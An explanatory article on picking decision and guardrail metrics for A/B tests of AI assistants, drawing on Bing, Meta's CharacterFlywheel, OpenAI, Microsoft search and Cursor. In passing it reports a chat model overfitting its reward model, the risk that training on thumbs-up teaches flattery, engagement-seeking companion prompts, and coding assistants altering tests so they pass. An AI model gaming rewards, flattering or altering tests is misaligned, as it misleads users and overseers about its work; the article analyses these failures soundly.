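# Choosing decision metrics and guardrails for A/B tests of AI assistants

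## What does an A/B test of an assistant decide?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a new one and compares their outcomes. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) traces the theory to the statistician Ronald Fisher's trials at an English agricultural station in the 1920s. Web companies adopted A/B testing to choose between page layouts, search rankings and advertisements. The makers of AI assistants, the chat and coding programs that run on large language models, now use it to decide whether a new model version should replace the current one. Before the test, the team picks a measure it wants to see rise and several others that it will not allow to get much worse. These measures are hard to choose because people bring an assistant everything from tax questions to loneliness and rarely report whether it helped.

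### Why a random split shows cause and effect

Suppose a company has built a new model for its chat assistant. It gives the new model to 5% of users (the treatment group) and sets aside another 5% who keep the current one (the control group). A hash function turns each account number into an effectively random group label, so the same person gets the same version on every visit. The company logs what both groups do for a week or two, then compares the averages.

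Suppose the company had instead offered the new model in a menu and compared the people who chose it with everyone else. Those people would have been its keenest users, who would have sent more messages that week on any model. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, gives an example of this error from Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software. Customers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often, because heavy users run into more of both and are also less likely to cancel.

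Random assignment spreads heavy users evenly over both groups. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) points out that it does the same with the season, a competitor's launch and every other outside influence, so the version is the only consistent difference between the groups. If the averages differ by more than chance would produce, the new version is the cause.

But chance alone can produce a sizable difference between the two groups. If a metric has standard deviation σ across users and each group has n users, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the usual 5% significance level detects a true difference four times out of five when that difference is about 2.8 standard errors, or 4σ/√n. Suppose users send an average of 20 messages a week, with a standard deviation of 40. The smallest change the test can reliably detect is about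 3.6% with 50,000 users in each group, and 0.8% with a million in each. *Introduction and Motivation* puts the usual size of an improvement to a key metric at between 0.1% and 2%, so a small test will miss most real gains and most real harms of the same size. Running the test longer may not help, because for many count metrics, as Dmitriev and colleagues note, the margin of error does not shrink as the experiment goes on.

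The team should also count the users in each group before it reads any result. If it planned equal groups and the logs contain clearly fewer users in treatment, something has removed users selectively. For example, the new version may crash on old phones before the app can send any data. Microsoft's experimenters call this imbalance a sample ratio mismatch, and it is usually enough to invalidate the experiment.

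Language models add two further complications. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests many small training adjustments separately and then merges them into one updated model. A test of the merged model measures only their combined effect, so the team cannot tell how much each adjustment contributed. The second complication is that people change what they ask. A fixed set of test questions gives both models the same prompts, but in an A/B test the model and its users generate the prompts together, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) sets out formally. If the new version writes better code, its users may start to bring it harder programming jobs, and its success rate could fall for that reason alone. That fall would be an effect of the new version, but it would not mean that the new version is worse.

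### The metric that decides

Most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment and base the decision on a handful. The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the metric, or weighted combination of metrics, used to decide whether to ship. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) say that the OEC must be measurable within the experiment and sensitive enough to register real changes, and that the team must believe that improving it helps achieve the organisation's long-term objectives. *Introduction and Motivation* says that the OEC should be measurable within one to two weeks and hard to game.

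Several obvious candidates for the decision metric fail. The share of users active each month takes months to measure. A company's share price barely responds to one change in one product, and *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a guide from Microsoft's experimentation group, also rejects it because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the change. Profit is quick to measure, but a team can game it by raising prices, which lifts profit within a fortnight and loses customers later. The guide also calls for directionality, meaning that a movement in a given direction should always be good or always be bad, whatever change the team is testing. Many measures of how people use an assistant lack this property.

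The experiment provides no evidence for the causal belief. Random assignment can show that a new version raised the number of visits in the second week, but the team has to establish elsewhere, or assume, that more visits in the second week lead to satisfied customers in the second year. If the OEC is badly chosen, even a flawless test will reliably pick bad versions.

*Organizational Metrics* (2020), also from the textbook, defines a goal metric as a measure of what the organisation ultimately wants. For an assistant, that might be the number of people who still find it worth paying for in three years. Goal metrics move slowly, so teams work with driver metrics, which are quicker and more sensitive measures that they believe lead to the goal, such as the share of new users who come back the following week. An OEC usually consists of driver metrics. A guardrail metric is one that a new version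 must not worsen by more than a set amount, however much it improves the OEC.

Page load time is a typical guardrail for a website. Almost any new feature slows the page slightly, and Microsoft's teams accept that but generally refuse a large slowdown. Guardrails can also reveal that a gain in one part of a product came from a loss in another. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives an example from Spotify, where an experiment meant to increase minutes of music also tracks minutes of podcasts, in case people have merely switched from podcasts to music. For an assistant, the natural guardrails are the rate of harmful answers, the delay before an answer begins and the cost of computing it. Each has a tolerated margin and a statistical test of whether any worsening stays within it.

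### The Bing bug

The best-known warning about choosing an OEC comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Two of Bing's top long-term goals at the time were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. When a bug in an experiment gave the treatment group very poor search results, Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, so either metric would have favored shipping the bug.

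People who did not find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked more advertisements, because the ordinary results had become useless and the advertisements looked better by comparison. Over a longer period, those people would have gone to a competitor.

To find a metric that would have got the sign right, the Bing team took its query count apart. The number of distinct queries in a month is the product of users per month, sessions per user and distinct queries per session, where a session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experimenters fix the number of users in each group when they design the test, so that factor drops out and leaves

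queries per user = queries per session × sessions per user.

Queries per user, the product of sessions per user and queries per session, can mislead. In a hypothetical test, the average user in the control group has 10 sessions in the month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in all. In the group with the bug, users need 2.3 queries per session and some begin to use the assistant less, so the average falls to 9.6 sessions. Queries per user still rise 10%, to 22.1, which hides the drop in sessions.

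A better search engine should lower queries per session and raise sessions per user. Queries per session can also fall because people gave up, so Kohavi and colleagues want it lower only if users complete the task. They want sessions per user to rise without any such condition, since people who got what they needed come back more often. Bing made sessions per user a key component of its OEC. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ends and the next begins.

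Higher revenue doesn't prove that a change did damage, either. In 2012 a Bing engineer tried a longer title line for advertisements, and revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. The increase set off an automatic alarm because it looked like an error. *Introduction and Motivation* counts the change among the best ideas in Bing's history because key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The bug would have ranked far above the longer title line on revenue alone.

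The idea that satisfied users come back more often was a reasonable assumption, and a later experiment gives it some support. In a test that could affect 3.8 million users, Microsoft blocked malware that had been inserting extra ads into Bing pages. Few would dispute that this made the pages better, and both sessions per user and search success rose.

Sessions per user has a weakness as a success metric, which is that it seldom moves. According to Microsoft's guide, in a well-optimised product it is very difficult to improve in a short time but falls very easily, which makes it a poor sign of success and a good guardrail. Microsoft has therefore recommended it both as a success metric and as a guardrail. The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to products of different ages, because a mature service has few improvements left that are big enough to bring people back more often,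 and many ways to drive them away.

Search researchers still rely on sessions per user. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) compared it with a newer metric, session success rate, which estimates how often a search session gave the user what they needed. On the same experiments, the success rate reached statistical significance about two and a half times as often. But the researchers used sessions per user as the ground truth for checking whether the success rate moved in the right direction. The two metrics agreed in seven of twelve experiments and disagreed in one, and the other four comparisons were inconclusive.

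### Longer conversations

For an assistant, messages per user equals messages per conversation times conversations per user, and messages per conversation is similarly hard to interpret. A person who sends twelve messages about a spreadsheet formula may have become curious about spreadsheets, or may have pasted in the same error six times. A new version that answers fully at the first attempt will shorten conversations, while one that keeps getting the formula wrong or ends every reply with an offer to do more will lengthen them. Kohavi and colleagues warned in 2012 that long search sessions may indicate frustration, but a search engine can at least record a click on a result as a hint that the user found something. In a chat, often the only sign of success is that the person stops typing, which people also do when they give up.

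Counting conversations instead of messages helps less than it did for Bing. Many people start a new conversation because the last one went wrong, while others continue the same one for months. A team can use Bing's rule of starting a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, but a failed attempt and a retry an hour later will still count as two sessions.

Coding assistants leave better evidence, because the programmer either takes a suggestion or does not. One feature of GitHub's assistant Copilot proposes the next edit to a file. GitHub has published A/B results for three releases of the model behind it, each against the version then in production:

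| Measure | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Acceptance rate | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Hide rate | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

GitHub counted all three releases as improvements, so neither a rise nor a fall in the number of suggestions consistently marked an improvement. The number of accepted edits would also have been a doubtful guide. If acceptance is a share of the suggestions shown, the May release left the number of accepted edits about the same (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00), and the November release lowered it by about 4.5%. A team using accepted edits as its OEC would have found no clear change in May and rejected the November release.

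Rates also need careful interpretation, because a change in the denominator changes the rate. When Microsoft's news site MSN moved a block of links higher up the page, clicks on the block rose by 74% and views of it rose by 200%, so the click-through rate fell by 40%. Dmitriev and colleagues still judged the result good. GitHub deliberately showed fewer suggestions because developers had complained of too many, so its acceptance rate is easier to trust.

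### The checks before the test

A candidate model has usually passed several checks before users see it. OpenAI described its own in May 2025. Offline evaluations score the model on stored test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff spend a long time talking to it, which the company calls a vibe check. Safety evaluations can block a launch, and at the time they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use.

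Other companies follow a similar order. GitHub tests models offline, then has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them in their daily work, and gives customers only the most promising candidates. Over one summer it tried nearly thirty, and none was strong enough to replace the May model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's work on chat models built to be engaging, adds a side-by-side comparison by human judges before release, when there is no live traffic to measure.

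The A/B test comes last partly because it is slow and exposes real people to any flaws in the candidate. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, credits it with measuring actual user outcomes, such as retention and task completion. According to the company's guide to evaluating AI agents, however, a test takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic, covers only the changes a team deploys, and gives little indication of why a metric moved unless someone can read the transcripts.

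Offline scores can spare a team some of these tests. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) checked one automatic evaluator against 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests of a conversational assistant. The evaluator's F1 score, which combines the share of its calls that were right with the share of real effects it found, was 81.1%, and it never predicted the wrong direction. It could abstain when its scores were unstable, which makes that record easier to achieve. Because the evidence comes from only eight experiments on a single assistant, it justifies using such a tool to choose which candidates to test first, but not to skip the test.

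The checks on an update will eventually disagree, and someone has to decide which to follow. OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days.

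## What do return and usage metrics measure?

A company that logs every visit and message can measure how many people return to its assistant and how much they use it during each visit. Both metrics are inexpensive to collect and cover every user, including the great majority who never give a thumbs up or down. Return visits are usually considered the better sign of quality because people have to choose to come back.

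### The case for return visits

The argument for measuring retention, like the argument for Bing's sessions per user, is that people come back to what is useful to them. Opening an assistant takes time, and someone it failed last week can try a rival, a search engine or a colleague instead. A return visit the following week also comes later than a rating, after the user has found out whether the code ran or the recommended restaurant was still open.

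In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. OpenAI argued that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will stay subscribed for the long term. It added that less time spent in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

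Logs record returns directly, but a team has to infer whether users completed their tasks, and one can happen without the other. For example, someone who learns how to fix a dripping tap may have no reason to come back for a month.

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, gave retention even more weight in a March 2026 interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). Asked to divide 100 points among the metrics on his dashboard, he said he would put all of them on long-term retention. He judges durable value by whether enough people come back in three months, because that means the product is solving their problems, and he said revenue follows from that. But he had just said that there is no single thing to optimise for, and decisions to ship models rest on proxies measured earlier, so his answer is better read as a statement of priorities than as a rule for those decisions.

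The interviewer had a chart from an outside data provider on which ChatGPT's retention curves "smile", meaning that the share of users who are still active falls at first and later rises. Turley said this happens because people need several months to work out which parts of their lives they can delegate, and because web search and personalisation gave them more reasons to return. If he is right, a short test will undervalue any feature that people are slow to discover.

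Retention for a whole product is weak evidence of how good its model is, however. Turley attributed about a third of ChatGPT's growth to removing obstacles, such as the need to log in, another third to product features and the rest to better models. An A/B test avoids this problem because both groups see the same login page and features, but it doesn't show why a particular person came back. They may have returned because the assistant remembers their projects, which makes it both more helpful and harder to leave, or because their employer paid for it and blocked the others.

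Some needs also arise only occasionally. Turley mentions doing taxes as one use of ChatGPT, and a taxpayer whom it served perfectly in April may count as lost by July. When ChatGPT was mainly a work tool, its use fell at weekends and in the summer, but those drops were not evidence that its answers had become worse.

Assistants that act without a prompt make returns even harder to interpret. OpenAI's Pulse prepares information for users without being asked, which Turley described as the model prompting the person. If opening one of these updates counts as a visit, the company can raise retention by sending more of them. An agent that books an appointment in the background may lower retention by saving the user a visit.

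### How to count a return

Retention in an A/B test is a simple average. Give each user a score of 1 if they were active in the chosen period after entering the test, and 0 if they were not. For a group of n users,

retention in period t = (number of the n users active in period t) / n.

The denominator has to remain the number of people who entered the test, so that a person who leaves counts as zero instead of dropping out of the calculation.

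The team still has to decide what "active" means and which period to use. "Seven-day retention" can mean the share of users active on the seventh day, or the share who came back at any time in the first seven days. Someone who returns on day 3 and day 9 counts as retained only under the second definition. Counting anyone who opens the app will give a higher figure than counting only those who send a message.

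The number of weekly active users can rise even when retention is poor, for example if ten million people abandon a product in a month and fifteen million try it for the first time. Weekly counts also aren't comparable with monthly ones. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) sets ChatGPT's nearly 1 billion weekly users beside 950 million monthly users for Google's Gemini. If 100 million people each opened an assistant on one random day a month, it would have 100 million monthly users but only about 23 million in any given week.

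### Meta's social characters

Few developers publish the formulas behind their usage metrics. Meta did in *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper about a product that lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use it for entertainment and company, so they often have no task to finish, and Meta made engagement itself the goal.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released versions 8 to 15 of the model. It ran a seven-day A/B test of each against the model then in production, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Its main indicators of success were two metrics it calls engagement breadth and engagement depth.

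Breadth starts from a yes-or-no record of whether each user engaged on each day. Let Yᵢ,d be 1 if user i engaged on day d and 0 otherwise. Over a window of D days and a group of n users,

breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ [(1/D) Σ_d Yᵢ,d].

Breadth is the fraction of days in a week on which a person chats, averaged over the whole group, including people who never chatted. Someone who chats on three days scores 3/7. Breadth is in effect daily return averaged over a week, so ten people who chat every day add as much to it as seventy who chat on only one day.

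Depth measures how much the active users do. If Sᵢ is user i's total engagement over the window, such as the number of messages sent,

depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0).

Meta reports each result as a lift, which is the percentage by which the test group's average exceeds the control group's. Because both averages are uncertain, it uses Fieller's theorem to compute a 95% interval for their ratio. A ratio r is in the interval if the test average minus r times the control average is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

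| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

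Meta's detailed figures show that six of the eight model versions improved both breadth and depth, although its headline figure is seven. Version 8 lost a little breadth, and version 12 lost depth. For versions 10, 11, 13 and 14, the 95% intervals for both gains excluded zero. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

Pictures, as well as better conversation, raised engagement. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which Meta credits with a 1.7% gain in breadth over a text-only baseline, nearly all of that version's lift. In version 10 the model began adding pictures without being asked, which Meta calls the main driver of that release's engagement.

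If every gain had lasted and each release had served as the baseline for the next, the eight lifts would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Meta shows engagement rising over the period but says model updates do not account for all of the rise. Each lift is a one-week result, and none shows whether the people who chatted more were better off.

### The failure of version 12

The two win rates in the table come from the reward models Meta uses to train its chat model. Training requires a score for each reply, and nobody can calculate how one reply will change next week's visits. Meta therefore trained reward models on human judges' choices to predict which of two replies is more engaging, then trained the chat model to produce replies that score well. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new chat model's reply higher than the old one's.

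Version 12 had the highest win rate of the series on user traffic, at 70.7%, but in the A/B test its breadth was flat and its depth fell by 2.9%. It won only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors who chat with the model. Meta attributes these results to overfitting, in which the chat model had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly but could not judge reliably.

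Meta then set a limit of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning. It says versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic. That version also produced the largest breadth gain, so the limit would have stopped one of the best releases. The gap distinguishes the failed release more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, the next widest. Any threshold is still a guess, because there was only one clear failure to base it on.

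Meta also tried to train on users' behaviour directly, building one model to predict whether a person would continue the conversation within ten minutes and another to predict a thumbs up. Both tended to agree with the main reward model, but Meta decided they were too easy to exploit as direct training targets. For example, users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to flatter. They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer. Meta kept both predictors only to help choose among candidate replies for the training data. Choosing between finished models by their engagement applies a similar but weaker pressure with each release.

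### How depth can fall when nobody writes less

Depth has a flaw unrelated to training. Suppose a company gives each of two versions to 1,000 people. In the control group, 100 people chat and send 1,000 messages in total. In the treatment group, 100 similar people also send 1,000 messages in total, but the new version's better opening line leads another 25 people, who would otherwise have ignored it, to send two messages each.

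| | Control | Treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Active users | 100 | 125 | +25% |
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
| Messages per active user (depth) | 10 | 8.4 | −16% |
| Messages per person assigned | 1.00 | 1.05 | +5% |

Depth falls by 16% even though nobody writes less and some people write more. Random assignment made the two groups of 1,000 comparable, but not the 100 and 125 active users within them, because those people became active only after they had used different versions. Comparing their depth therefore has the same weakness as comparing people who chose a new model from a menu with people who did not.

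Depth can also mislead by rising solely because a new version loses users. If the current version has the 125 active users and the new one drives away the 25 light ones, depth rises from 8.4 to 10. This 19% gain is about as large as the best that Meta reported.

Breadth offers some protection because it averages over everyone. In the example, suppose the regular users chat on three days of the week and the newcomers on one. Breadth then rises by about 8% in the treatment group, which gives the team a reason to look again at the fall in depth. In Meta's results, version 13's breadth rose along with its depth, so a loss of light users is unlikely to explain the 19.4% rise in depth. Version 12's breadth barely changed, so it is equally unlikely that an influx of newcomers lowered its depth.

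Messages per person assigned is a safer measure of volume. It equals the share of assigned people who are active multiplied by depth, the average number of messages per active person. Reporting all three figures shows whether an increase came from more active people or from more messages from each.

### Counting seconds

Some companies prefer to measure time spent. In January 2024, Elon Musk advertised the growth of his social network X with a chart of total seconds of use, which averaged 360.7 billion over seven days (Robison, 2024). Musk later brought a similar measure to xAI, which makes the assistant Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that he repeatedly championed "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with the chatbot, in meetings. The claim comes from two unnamed people, and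 xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

Treating more active seconds as success is close to the opposite of OpenAI's stated position that less time is often a sign of success. Active seconds increase when a user is absorbed, but also when the answer is slow, long or wrong. They increase fastest when a product is designed to hold people's attention. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the instructions that xAI had written for Grok's companion characters. One character was told to be extremely jealous and expect the user's undivided adoration, and another to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. Siddiqui and colleagues do not claim that an A/B test on active seconds selected these instructions, but a test with that metric as its OEC would have favoured them if they worked as intended.

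Growth in users is also an unreliable sign that a product is good for people. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in part of January 2026 than in the same part of December. At the time, Grok's sexualised images of real women were drawing worldwide criticism and official investigations. The controversy may have brought in some of the new users.

Companies also choose which figures to publish for their effect. In *AI's metrics question*, a June 2025 essay, Evans remarks that everyone picks the metric that makes them look best, as earlier technology companies did with registered users and app counts. Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX* reports 117 million users for Grok but about 1.9 million subscribers to its premium SuperGrok tiers, or 1.6%. Grok is built into X, so a count of its users doesn't show how many would have sought it out.

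OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, and for a broader range of tasks. The range of tasks, one of OpenAI's newer measures, is slightly better evidence of usefulness. Someone who began with recipes and now brings a lease and a spreadsheet has probably found the earlier answers good enough to trust ChatGPT with more. A company could still inflate this measure by suggesting new tasks at the end of every reply.

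### Speed, sensitivity and error

Choosing among these metrics partly means deciding how long to wait. The sensitivities below are typical but vary with the product.

| Metric | Earliest useful reading | Sensitivity | What it can wrongly favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily return | The next day, or a week for a steadier average | High if people have daily reasons to come | Reminders, compulsive habits, failed tasks that need another attempt |
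| Weekly return | The second week | Lower, because one visit counts as much as ten | Notifications, recurring chores that the assistant never quite finishes |
| Three-month retention | About 90 days | Low for any single change | Stored memories and subscriptions that make leaving costly, employers' licences |
| Time spent | The same day | High, though a few very heavy users add noise | Slow or wordy answers, confusion, emotional hooks |

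Meta's eight tests allow a rough comparison of sensitivity. Depth moved by more than its margin of error in six tests, and breadth did in five. Depth had wider margins, but its changes were usually larger too. A team that wants a clear result within a week will therefore tend to choose volume, even though it is harder to interpret than return.

Chance variation is not the main difficulty with three-month retention. A yes-or-no metric with average p has a standard deviation σ of √(p(1−p)), and with n users in each group, the smallest detectable change is 4σ/√n. If each group has 100,000 users and half of them return, that is 0.63 percentage points, or about 630 more returning users, whether retention is measured after a week or after three months.

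Long-term retention is hard to measure because the product changes in the meantime. Meta released its eight versions roughly three to six weeks apart. To measure three-month retention for any one of them, it would have had to keep a group of users on that version until it was two or more releases old.

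## Can task success be read from behaviour?

Task success means users did what they came to do. It is a strong candidate for the OEC because it is close to the goal, and because it counts as a success the user who fixed a dripping tap and had no reason to come back. A rise in the share of completed tasks is also an improvement whatever the team changed, provided people bring the same tasks as before.

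Product logs rarely record what users do with an assistant's answer outside the product. If the assistant drafts a cover letter, the log doesn't show whether the applicant sent it, rewrote it or threw it away, or whether they got an interview weeks later. A team has to infer task success from what the user did next inside the product, and often the user did nothing more there.

### Good abandonment

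Search engines had this problem before assistants did. A person looks up a pharmacy's opening hours, reads them at the top of the results page and leaves without clicking. Search researchers call this good abandonment, because the page has already met the user's need. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) explains that people also leave without clicking when no result looks worth opening. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) adds interruptions and aimless searching as reasons.

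Users often leave a search without clicking because the results page has already answered their question, which is known as good abandonment. According to *Why Don't You Click* (2021), Li and colleagues examined search logs in 2009 and found that a large share of abandoned searches were good abandonment, especially on phones. *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) cites evidence that users often intend to read the answer on the results page, which makes particular sense on a slow mobile connection. A search engine that treated every visit without a click as a failure would therefore count many successful searches as failures.

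In a chat, good abandonment is the normal way for a successful conversation to end, and it looks just like giving up.

### How Microsoft estimates success

Microsoft now shows answers written by language models on its search results pages, so it needed a metric that could separate good abandonment from bad. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* describes its session success rate, which starts with human judgments. The researchers drew sessions at random from groups defined by device, session length and how common the query was. Trained judges reviewed each session from beginning to end, including the queries, clicks, time spent on each page and a video recording. Each query label and each session label combined at least two judgments.

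| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked queries | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| Abandoned queries | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) |
| Sessions | 2,742 (85.3%) | 474 (14.7%) |

More than half of the abandoned queries had succeeded, and 6.5% of the clicked ones had failed. These shares do not show how often Microsoft's search works in general, because the researchers deliberately oversampled phone sessions and sessions with several queries, which are harder to interpret.

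The next step was to train models that predict the judges' labels from behaviour the search engine can log during an experiment. The models treat clicked and abandoned queries separately. After a click, a long stay on the linked page and no rephrasing that suggests the person was struggling point to success. Without a click, success is more likely if the person paid attention to the results page, did not immediately scroll down or scan deep into the list, and did not then rephrase the query. No single signal is enough. For example, a long stay on the results page may mean that the person was reading the answer or that they could not find one.

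Each query gets a prediction ŷ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the score for a session s with nₛ queries is their average:

SSRₛ = (1/nₛ) Σᵢ ŷₛᵢ.

If a person searches three times and succeeds twice, the session scores 0.67. The researchers also tried counting a session as successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but averaging across queries worked best.

### How accurate the estimate is

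A model that labelled every query a success would be right 82.4% of the time on this sample, slightly more often than Microsoft's model at 81.0%. The researchers therefore rely on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Microsoft's model scores 0.75 on queries overall, 0.68 on abandoned queries and 0.68 on whole sessions. An earlier rule for abandoned queries scored 0.45.

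A simple rule that counts every clicked query as a success and every abandoned one as a failure does surprisingly well against the judges' labels. It correctly identifies 82.3% of successes and 73.2% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.78. The researchers reject it as a baseline because it treats all abandoned queries alike. This also makes it unsuitable for A/B tests. If a new version puts better answers on the page, people click less, and the rule counts the improvement as more failures.

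Errors in the labels also shrink the effects that a test can see. Suppose the model recognises a share a of successes and a share b of failures, and that both shares are the same in treatment and control. Then

measured difference in success rate = (a + b − 1) × true difference.

Balanced accuracy is (a + b)/2, so when it is 0.75, the factor a + b − 1 is 0.5. A new version that truly raises the success rate of queries by one percentage point will appear to raise it by half a point.

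The more serious danger is that the new version changes the model's error rates. Suppose 80% of queries succeed in both groups, but a new page layout makes failures harder to recognise, so the model counts an extra 5% of them as successes in treatment. Measured success rises by one point (0.2 × 5), the same rise a real two-point gain would produce, although actual success has not changed. Microsoft does not use the metric when a change affects the data the metric depends on, such as the record of what was visible on the page, and it checks that this data is equally complete in both groups. Those checks will not detect a layout that leaves the data complete but changes what scrolling means, so human judges have to label new sessions from time to time.

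### Agreement with sessions per user

Twelve experiments compared the metric with sessions per user, and agreement depended on the kind of change. In the seven that changed the ranking or presentation of results, the two metrics agreed six times and one comparison was inconclusive. In the five that changed something else, such as the interface or how the page earned money, they agreed once and disagreed once, and three comparisons were inconclusive. The overall totals therefore make the metric look more reliable for broader changes than it is.

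*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* acknowledges that agreement with a usage metric does not prove that either metric measures success. A livelier results page could bring people back more often and hold their attention in a way the model classifies as success, whether or not they found what they needed. The researchers also checked agreement only in experiments where sessions per user had moved significantly, which are the ones where a team least needs a second metric. The evidence that the new metric is more sensitive comes from a separate set of about 4,000 experiments, and most of its extra detections there have no significant movement in sessions per user to compare with.

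The metric is most convincing when it is used to explain a result. In one experiment with a new ranking model, clicks improved, but the estimated rate of good abandonment fell and overall success did not significantly change. In another, an older click-based metric got worse while good abandonment improved. Both times the team investigated further instead of immediately shipping or rejecting the change. Microsoft uses the metric alongside its older measures of success.

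A team working on an assistant would have a harder job because most chat answers contain nothing to click. The team would mostly have to rely on the kind of evidence on which Microsoft's model scores 0.68.

### Traces left by different tasks

How much a team can learn depends on what people were trying to do.

| Task | Sign of success | When it arrives | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | The user does not ask again in other words | Minutes | Giving up, or believing a wrong answer |
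| Code edit | The code is still in the project | Days or weeks | A project that nobody touches again |
| Code with automated tests | The tests pass | Minutes | Tests that miss the fault, or that the assistant altered |
| Customer support | The customer does not get in touch again | Days | Giving up, or using another channel |
| Personal advice | None that the assistant can see | Months, if ever | Thanks from someone who has not yet acted on it |

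For factual questions, it is useful to distinguish repeated requests from new ones. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and then how long to boil it at high altitude has probably moved on to a second question, but someone who follows up with "no, I meant soft-boiled" has not had the first one answered. Simple word matching cannot separate these cases, so a model has to compare the meaning of the messages. Even then, the signal misses errors the user doesn't notice, such as a wrong date for the Battle of Lepanto, because the user has no reason to rephrase the question.

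Automated tests are the most direct of these signals because they do not depend on the user's judgment. But they are narrow. A test for a shopping cart may confirm that the total is correct without checking whether the "pay" button works, and the metric excludes any project that has no tests.

### Code that stays

Coding assistants are among the few that can check later what happened to their work. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, does this in A/B tests of the software that supplies its models with files and tools. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It falls when users rewrite the code themselves or have the agent fix it. GitHub similarly tracks accepted and retained characters for Copilot.

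Programmers accept a suggestion with one keystroke, often before running the code, so acceptance is weaker evidence of task success. Cursor reported in September 2025 that a new autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, but neither figure measures how much of the accepted code remained a week later. Acceptance rates for larger pieces of work have the same limitation. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite research in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of the sets of changes written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They regard it as an open question whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality or to problems that build up over months.

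Cursor has published two sets of test results that include kept code. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) describes a test in which both groups used the same model, but only one group's agent could search code by meaning as well as by exact text. With the extra tool, kept code rose by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Without it, users sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction. The overall effect was small partly because many requests need no search. The gain was larger in big codebases, where searching is harder, as one would expect if the tool was helping.

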